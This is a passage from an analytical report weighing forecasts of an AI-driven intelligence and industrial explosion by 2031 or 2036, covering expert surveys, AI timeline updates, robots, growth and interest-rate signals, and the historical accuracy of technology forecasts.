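None of this shows how fast AI would improve once it did the research itself, which METR (2025) asked about directly in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to match that. The experts gave a median of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027, so a surge that started in 2028 could easily come too late.

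METR also asked the forecasters what would change their minds. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 percent, almost the same as the experts' 20.5 percent. So the groups disagree less about the software loop than about whether AI will soon be good enough to drive it. With only 18 people, though, one or two different answers could have moved the medians a lot.

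### The AI Futures Project's change of mind

The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario imagines an intelligence explosion in that year, expects far more from the next two years than the panel does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

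These forecasts have changed a lot in a year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

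The main reason for the November change was METR's study of Anthropic, which reported a 1.9-fold rise in the pace of benchmark gains. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4 percent.

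They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gain from each extra point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
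| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming software alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of the methods use data from the same company, so the agreement between these dates is less impressive than it looks. The 1.7 could also be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.4, given METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and the same 80 percent share. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) reports that METR got speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions were. The February date comes from the few runs in which the model had predicted such a fast speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues haven't yet worked out why most of its runs were wrong.

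Even with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the software loop could fall short of the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated, so the first premise would still be unproven. But if the forecast is right, observers will have about four years before the end of 2031 to see whether each generation of AI improves the next one faster.

Sentinel, another forecasting group, has also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). The new date is well inside the five-year horizon. The expert panel answered its AGI question before METR's study came out, so some of the gap between the panel and these two groups may close when the institute asks again. Most of the gap will probably remain, because the panel's median date is more than twenty years later.

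### Chips and electricity

The expert panel expects AI's physical infrastructure to grow quickly, but at a pace that ordinary investment could explain. The figures below are the median expert's forecasts for data centres of at least 100 megawatts worldwide and for AI's electricity use in the United States.

| | Starting level | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of large data centres | 36 gigawatts (2024) | 92 gigawatts | |
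| AI's share of American electricity | About 1% | 7% | 12% |

The data-centre forecast implies a doubling about every four and a half years. It is close to the middle of the IEA's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts, and superforecasters and the public gave slightly lower figures. The forecast may be too low, because if SpaceX gets close to the 10 gigawatts Musk hopes for by the end of 2027, one company will have supplied about a sixth of the forecast increase.

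AI's share of electricity is a poor test of an industrial explosion. New steelworks and robot factories would also use electricity, so AI's share could stay at 10 percent while total electricity output doubled every two years. A forecast of that total would be more useful.

METR's pilot came closer to the question of whether AI will speed up its own supply of chips. Both experts and superforecasters thought the growth of physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate significantly before 2029. They expected any sudden speed-up to come mainly from improvements made after a model's main training run. These forecasts count against the second premise in the near term, but they don't look far enough ahead to be much help in judging the effect of new chip factories.

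METR also asked about extreme changes in society, including world energy consumption doubling within a year. The median expert gave each of these events more than an 18 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Experts generally thought such an acceleration would mean AGI and that AGI would transform energy use, while superforecasters expected physical barriers and human decisions to get in the way.

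The superforecasters have the better argument for the next five years. For them to be wrong, the whole world's energy use would have to grow faster than American electricity output does on Binder's fastest route to a robot economy, where it takes about four years to double. Over longer periods, their probability of less than 0.5 percent looks too low, because it implies that Binder is almost certainly wrong.

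### Robots

Robot forecasts vary a lot depending on whether they cover price, usefulness or the number produced. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* gives a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Unitree already sells a humanoid for less than that, so the learning requirement is harder to meet than the price. A robot that meets both might still be unable to do industrial work such as mining, even if it folds laundry well.

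Robot developers disagree about when robots will be useful. According to Caixin Global (2026), the chairman of ACE Robotics expects a tipping point by 2027, and the founder of Robot Era expects commercially viable humanoids in another five to ten years. The chief scientist of the phone maker Vivo's robotics laboratory thinks a breakthrough is ten years away, because cheap training data is hard to get. A breakthrough that late would put the start of a robot build-out at the end of the ten-year horizon.

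Deloitte forecasts that annual sales of conventional industrial robots could pass a million by 2030, about twice the 2026 level (Robotics 24/7, *Deloitte*). That would be fast growth for an established industry, but an intelligence explosion driven by AI and robot-built factories would require much faster growth.

Epoch AI's figure for humanoids, 5 to 15 million a year by 2030, is much higher. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, explain the reasoning behind this kind of estimate. They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, then use past industries, factory construction times and the supply of parts to estimate how quickly production could grow. The result is an estimate of what manufacturers could produce if the robots were good enough, not a prediction that they will be.

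Employment forecasts suggest that most people don't expect robots to replace workers on a large scale by the mid-2030s. Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament expect American employment to fall 1.9 percent by 2030 and 3.4 percent by 2035, according to preliminary figures published by Renaissance Philanthropy (2026). In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, one professional forecaster points out that replacing seven million workers would take a lot of robots, however capable they were. But employment is an ambiguous sign, because Binder's early investment boom could raise it for a while.

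### Economic growth

The forecasts closest to the combined claim come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In its rapid scenario, AI can create important new technologies on its own and run companies as well as a very good chief executive, and robots can do every task in autonomous factories. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance that this scenario would best describe the world in 2030.

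In such a world, all the technology needed for the first and third premises would be largely in place. The economists still predicted fairly ordinary growth. The table combines their figures with those for AI experts in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*:

| Median forecast of annual American growth | 2030 | 2050 | Doubling time at the 2050 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, with AI progress as they expect it | 2.5% | 2.5% | 28 years |
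| Economists, in the rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI experts, in the rapid scenario | 3.7% | 5.3% | 13 years |

Neither group expects anything like an industrial explosion. Even in Binder's slower cases, the economy doubles every two to three years, while the top of the economists' 80 percent range for 2050 in the rapid scenario is 7 percent growth a year, which would double the economy in about ten years.

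The low figures for 2030 are easy to defend. If robots have only just become good enough by then, there won't have been time to build many factories. The economists also mention how long it takes to build power plants and data centres, and they expect companies to need years to reorganise around AI.

Those reasons are much weaker for 2050. Twenty years is enough time for at least four generations of chip factories, even if each takes five years. Some economists point out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10 percent, but no economy has had factories that run without workers. Others mention war, social collapse or people choosing to leave work, any of which could keep growth low. The survey shows that economists don't expect automation to cause explosive growth, but it doesn't refute the mechanism Binder and Forethought describe.

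The survey has no growth figure for 2036. Its rapid-scenario forecasts for 2030 and 2050 are only 0.2 percentage points apart, so the economists presumably don't expect a surge in between.

### One company

None of these questions is about whether a single combined organisation will pull ahead of specialised firms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later round of the panel, lists topics including catastrophes, cybercrime and limits on releasing AI models, but not this one. The sixth premise therefore has no forecast to compare with Musk's own.

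The closest questions come from the panel's late-2025 survey. The median expert expected leading AI companies' stock-market or private valuation per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040. That would be a substantial increase, but the figure should rise much faster if AI were about to replace nearly all of a company's staff.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert said 2032, the public 2031 and superforecasters 2033. A company that small would probably rent its computing and buy everything else from other firms, because it could hardly own a chip factory and the mines that supply it. Its success would therefore be evidence for specialisation.

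## How accurate technology forecasts have been at each horizon

According to a well-known saying, people overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. If that applies to AI, the forecasts for 2031 may be too high and the ones for 2036 too low.

### Amara's law

Most people attribute the saying to Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future, a think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates it to 1978, while Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, reports that Amara's colleagues place it in the 1960s or 1970s. Bill Gates made a similar remark, and Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* suggests that he may have been paraphrasing Amara. The idea was already circulating by 1965, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider printed a version and called it "a modern maxim". In his version,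 people underestimate what can happen in "five or ten years". Both of the claim's horizons would then count as the long run, and even the five-year forecasts, for 2031, would be too low.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives two reasons for the bias. Enthusiasts forget the mundane obstacles that limit a new technology's early effect, and people overlook how its consequences compound over long periods. Both are plausible, but we can't work out from either how long the short run lasts, so people can use the saying to explain almost any forecast that missed.

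### Scoring old forecasts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as correct if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the years it looked ahead, so one made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports results from an earlier study by Fye, Mullins and others, which applied the same rule to technology forecasts.

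| Length of forecast | Hits in the earlier study | Hits in Mullins's study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 years | 38–39% | |
| 6 to 10 years | 38–39% | 34% (10 years only) |
| 11 to 20 years | 14% | 33% |
| More than 20 years | | 36% |

The hit rate in the earlier study was the same at five years as at ten, but the rule allows bigger errors in longer forecasts. An event predicted for the end of 2031 would count as a hit if it happened between mid-2030 and mid-2033, a three-year window. An event predicted for the end of 2036 would have a six-year window. Equal hit rates therefore suggest that the typical error, in years, roughly doubles between the two horizons.

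It is unclear why accuracy fell after ten years in one study and not in the other. Mullins included subjects such as population, which may be easier to predict, but the technology forecasts alone were right 37 percent of the time.

Accuracy depended more on the forecasting method than on the horizon. Forecasts that extended a measured trend were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for expert opinion. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, so the 16 percent figure may reflect that report more than experts in general.

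Mullins's results also provide a partial test of Amara's law. If people underestimate the long run, events should tend to arrive earlier than long-range forecasters expect, but Mullins found them about equally likely to come early or late. That analysis covered only the 236 events that had happened, out of 423 forecasts. Including the predictions that hadn't come true would probably shift the results towards over-optimism. So the data don't support the law's claim that people underestimate the long run, and they can't test its claim about the short run.

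Kott and Perconti report much higher accuracy, mainly because their scoring standard was more generous. They collected 81 predictions from the 1990s, some from a novel, about military technology in 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them 0.76 out of 1 on average. A prediction earned full marks if at least one technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype by 2020, no matter how early the prototype had arrived. By that standard, one working robot factory would make a prediction of robot factories correct, but an industrial explosion needs thousands.

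### Probabilities at five, ten and 25 years

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) concludes that it is hard to learn much from old forecasts. Many are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use by 1988, but didn't specify how accurate those had to be. Most forecasters also didn't state how confident they were, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated (if they were 50 percent sure) or overconfident (if they were 90 percent sure).

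The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If you give something a 90 percent chance and it happens, you score $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$. If it doesn't happen, you score $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50 percent.

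*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used the Brier score to grade forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had estimated the chances that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers or that particular borders would change. The table compares their scores with those from always predicting no change.

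| Horizon | Nuclear powers, forecasters | Nuclear powers, "no change" | Borders, forecasters | Borders, "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell gradually, and at ten years the forecasters still clearly beat the rule. But there were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and their scores look good partly because most borders don't change. When a border did change within ten years, the specialists had given that an average chance of only 37 percent. An intelligence explosion would be a much bigger break with the past than a new border. Someone who gives it a 1 percent chance every year will have an almost perfect Brier score until the year it happens.

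Tetlock and colleagues also warn that people underestimate how quickly risk adds up over time. If the chance of an explosion by the end of 2031 is 20 percent, and the following five years are just as risky, the chance by the end of 2036 is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36 percent.

### Forecasts about AI

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants assigned to results AI later achieved.

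| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters did so by more. A forecast of 2.3 percent for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. But the misses weren't independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four questions wrong.

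Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but no more accurate than extending the current trend. That is a good reason to start from the trend when forecasting AI, although it doesn't help much in judging whether the trend is about to steepen.

The AI Futures Project at first made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed the first year of the scenario they had helped write in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but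 it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted, and has since moved further ahead of the scenario, according to a later reply on Second Thoughts.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65 percent figure by averaging across categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, because nearly half of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Their prediction about how much AI would speed up AI research also scored badly, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025.

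One of their misses matters for the sixth premise. They imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 they put the real lead at zero to two months.

The AI Futures Project's model put the move from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030 if progress continued at the slower pace. By November, nine months after the one-year grade, the project again thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so the grade, though honest, was a poor guide to the project's later views.

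AI is hard to predict even a year ahead. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts, rating 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

### Software and physical machines

The people who underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 32, and experts by a factor of 60.

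Older studies found a similar gap between computing and everything else. Forecasts scored by Kott and Perconti averaged 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information but 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protective equipment. Albright (2002) checked forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. He judged about 80 percent of those in computing and communications correct, but less than half in every other field. He thinks computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967. Robots don't yet have as long a record of steadily falling costs.

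Forecasts of driverless cars such as Musk's went wrong because the cars have to work on real roads, which takes more than good software. A car that can handle only 95 percent of journeys safely still needs a driver, even though 95 percent would be a very good score on an AI benchmark. Robots in mines and on building sites will probably need human operators too if they are only that reliable.

More forecasters could follow the example of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, for years up to 2050. He began scoring them a year later in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019) and plans to continue every year. Because he fixed the dates in advance, he can't quietly move them when a technology is late.

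### AI as a forecaster

AI systems are getting good at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

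A few months earlier, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) had collected objections to the comparison. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, which AI can look up quickly. If enough systems enter, one may win by luck.

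Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. Its best evidence was that superforecasters still had a large lead on the questions from prediction platforms, but that lead had disappeared by July. The institute accepts that the 2024 baseline is getting old and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In another competition, the spring Metaculus Cup, two people finished ahead of the best AI. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, thinks the best people and the best AI systems are too close to tell apart. He also quotes a prediction by Kapoor and Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Parity fits that prediction, but they will be wrong if AI moves well ahead over the next year or two.

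Success on ForecastBench is little evidence of accuracy about 2036, because AI systems can appear on its main leaderboard as soon as 50 days after they submit their forecasts. The evidence for superforecasters' accuracy has a similar limit. Muehlhauser points out that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the research tournament that first identified them, ran for one to six months. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on near-term questions had no clear connection with their views on long-term risks.

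Agreement between forecasters doesn't solve this problem. Two AI forecasters gave Alexander estimates of 7 and 8.8 percent for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. All three estimates could be right, or they could share the same error because they were based on the same evidence.

### How much wider a ten-year range should be

*How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) provides a way to estimate how much faith to lose in a trend as it stretches further ahead. It treats the cost of a technology as falling at a steady percentage rate, with random shocks along the way. The shocks accumulate, and the forecaster may also have misjudged the underlying rate. If $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ is the number of years of past data, the typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to

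$$\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

With five years of data, the forecast error at ten years, measured on a log scale, is about 1.7 times the error at five. The ratio falls to about 1.4 with a very long record and approaches 2 with a very short one. Many AI trends have only a few years of data, so 1.7 is a reasonable minimum for them. If a five-year forecast could be three times too high or too low, a ten-year forecast should allow for being nearly seven times too high or too low.

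Getting the same answer from a second method isn't a good reason to narrow a forecast's range. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend past cost trends over time with forecasts based on how much manufacturers have produced in total. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

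The formula also assumes that the underlying rate stays the same, but an intelligence explosion would change that rate. For this claim, it seems sensible to make the ten-year range about twice as wide as the five-year one, which also fits the doubling of date errors in the older studies.

Being less certain about when an explosion will happen can make an early one much more likely, even if your best guess stays the same. Suppose your best guess is the end of 2040 and your uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years. The chance of an explosion would be about 16 percent by the end of 2036 and 1 percent by the end of 2031. If you doubled the standard deviation to eight years, those chances would rise to 31 and 13 percent.

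Past errors suggest allowing a greater chance that AI software will arrive early and that factories and robots will arrive late. The adjustment for software should be small, because many forecasters have already moved their dates earlier and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. The adjustment for factories and robots should be larger. If an intelligence explosion needs both, it can't start until the later one arrives, so the usual delays in physical projects would weaken the five-year claim more than the ten-year one. If software alone is enough, those delays matter much less, and past errors give more reason to worry that the explosion will come earlier than forecast.

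## How to turn the claim into tests

Unless people agree beforehand on what would count as an intelligence explosion, they could still disagree in 2036 about whether one has happened. Published definitions already differ on how fast the economy must grow. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) sets the threshold at 20 percent a year, while *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) sets it at 30 percent. Growth of 25 percent a year, which would double the economy about every three years, would meet the first threshold but not the second.

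### Rewriting a forecast

A forecast that anyone can score must include an actor, a quantity, a threshold and a date. It also needs resolution criteria, which are rules that people agree on in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

Cunningham and colleagues quote a May 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be "an AI system powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". This is better than most public forecasts because it has a date and a probability. But almost any new model is a successor of some kind, and because of the word "could", a system could meet the forecast without ever building one. The table shows one way to tighten the forecast.

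| | Clark's forecast | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Any AI system | A model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google |
| Quantity | Ability to build a successor | The new model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with that of the model that built it |
| Threshold | None | At least 5 points higher, with no more training compute |
| Date | End of 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Resolution criteria | None | An outside evaluator checks the company's records and confirms that no person wrote code, chose experiments or rescued a failed training run |

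Five points is a little more than developers have usually gained by doubling training compute. One point would be too low, since only one point separates Claude Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7. The limit on compute stops a company from passing the test by buying more chips.

The new version is harder to satisfy, so Clark's 60 percent doesn't apply to it and he would have to give a new number. Another drawback is that the answer will be no if every company decides it's too dangerous to let AI build a model unsupervised, even if AI is capable of it.

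### Conditional questions

One way round that problem is to ask how likely an attempt is to succeed if a company makes one. This is called a conditional question, and forecasters are scored on it only if a company makes an attempt.

Suppose two forecasters each give a 9 percent chance that AI will be able to do all remote work by 2030 and that robot output will then double within two years. The first gives AI a 10 percent chance of being ready by 2030, and robot output a 90 percent chance of doubling if it is. The second gives 90 percent and 10 percent. Only the conditional question, "If AI can do all remote work by 2030, will robot output double within two years?", shows that the first doubts AI will be ready in time, while the second doubts it would have that effect on robot output.

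In METR's pilot survey, experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about timing when they forecast AI progress, but about mechanism when they forecast energy use.

The robot question needs refining, though. Smart Analytics Global already forecasts that humanoid shipments will nearly triple every two years, so a doubling in two years would fall short of its forecast. The same growth would be more significant for conventional industrial robots, whose annual sales Deloitte expects to double in about four years.

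Forecasters should also estimate what will happen to robot output if AI *can't* do all remote work by 2030. If their two estimates are the same, they don't think AI matters much to robot output. Even a large difference might have another cause, because investment in robots would probably also be higher if AI advanced quickly.

### Signs that separate rival views

A good test is one where people who disagree about the claim predict different results. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. A further rise to 99 percent would settle very little, because both people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who think AI is a normal technology could have predicted it.

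Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change someone's mind. In this invented example, a person gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true and picks a sign that has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 15 percent chance if it's false. Out of 100 possible futures, the claim is true in 20, and the sign appears in 12 of those. The claim is false in the other 80, and the sign appears in 12 of those too. So if the sign appears, the claim's probability rises to 12 in 24, or 50 percent. If the sign doesn't appear, the claim is true in 8 of the remaining 76 futures, so its probability falls to about 11 percent.

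Now suppose the claim is about 2036 but the person looks for the sign in 2031. Even if the claim is true, the sign may not have had time to appear, so the chance of seeing it by then is only 30 percent. It appears in 6 of the 20 futures in which the claim is true and, as before, in 12 of the other 80. Seeing it raises the probability of the claim from 20 percent to 33 percent, and not seeing it lowers the probability only to 17 percent. If the sign hasn't appeared by 2031, that should therefore lower the probability of the ten-year claim much less than that of the five-year one.

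It's easy to count the same evidence twice. A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 50 to 80 percent if it were independent of the first, but it adds nothing if it appears whenever the first one does. Many of the signs that AI research is speeding up come from Anthropic, so they are probably far from independent.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus made the best-known attempt to check for an economic singularity in real data. His tests depend on whether information can replace the other things an economy needs, such as labour, energy and raw materials. He argues that if it replaces them easily, rapid progress in computing eventually speeds up the whole economy, but otherwise further progress eventually stops mattering.

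In Nordhaus's example, the number of workers stays constant, information capital such as computers and software improves by 10 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Nordhaus drew six predictions from this kind of model, added one about consumer spending, and compared them with American data up to 2014.

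| Prediction | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest | From 1929 to 2012, spending shifted towards goods that became relatively more expensive | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 and declined slightly | Negative |
| The owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Their share rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
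| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| The amount of capital per unit of output rises quickly | It fell in all three periods between 1960 and 2012 | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
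| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | Negative |

Even the two positive results put the singularity a long way off. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year once capital receives about 80 percent of income, which would happen around 2100 if the recent trend continued. That date is probably too late, because he extended the trend in a straight line, whereas change in his model speeds up. Nordhaus still concluded in the final version of the paper (2021) that the singularity was not near.

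Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* leaves out the consumer test and counts four failures among the other six tests. It also notes that growth accelerates in the model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model has no AI that does research, so its failure is only weak evidence against the first premise.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators, splits one of them (the share of information capital) into three measures, and adds seven new ones. On 1 July 2026 the lab rated two of the 12 as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. The two rated strong were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. These ratings shouldn't change anyone's mind much, because both shares were already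 rising before today's AI and the lab deliberately counts a trend's persistence as evidence.

The lab dropped the test of capital per unit of output because it isn't clear which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expected it to rise, but the lab thinks each machine would eventually produce so much more that the ratio would fall.

One of the lab's additions is useful for testing the third premise. It measures the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every stage of the supply chain. For electronics, the share would be 100 percent if machines made the products, mined the metals and built the factories without human labour. The actual share is flat or falling slightly. A rise would not necessarily mean more automation, because higher profit margins at a company like Nvidia would also count as income from capital.

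Productivity figures are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average rate of the past decade. Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the benefits of AI are starting to show. But his lab's tracker rates labour productivity as neutral, and The Overshoot argues that the excitement is based more on expectations than on hard data.

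### What interest rates can show

Economic statistics describe the past, while bond prices depend on what investors expect. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers have to offer them more interest. The same is true if they expect AI to kill everyone, because their savings would be useless. Chow and colleagues therefore propose watching long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard version of the relationship is

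$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption, $\delta$ is the yearly chance of extinction, and $\gamma$ is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If $\gamma$ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 30 percent adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate.

Investors are never that certain, so the effect would be much smaller. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that by the end of 2036 an extra dollar will be almost worthless to them, because of abundance or extinction. They would pay about a fifth less for a bond that pays out then, which would add a little over 2 percentage points to its annual interest rate. If they expected an explosion to start only in 2035, they wouldn't expect to be much richer when the bond paid out, so the rate would hardly move.

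Chow and colleagues found that high rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They call this only suggestive because the observations aren't independent. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. They prefer bonds to shares as a test of investors' expectations because AI could raise future profits while higher interest rates made those profits worth less today.

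Later evidence casts doubt on the test. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

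The simplest reading is that investors became less hopeful about growth or less worried about catastrophe, but Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI may go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. Wealthy households may save most of their gains. AI may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields are bad news for growth. In a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of models that anyone can download, so the pace of AI progress can't be the whole explanation.

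Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. If growth brings medical treatments that nobody can buy today, for example, people might save more to afford them.

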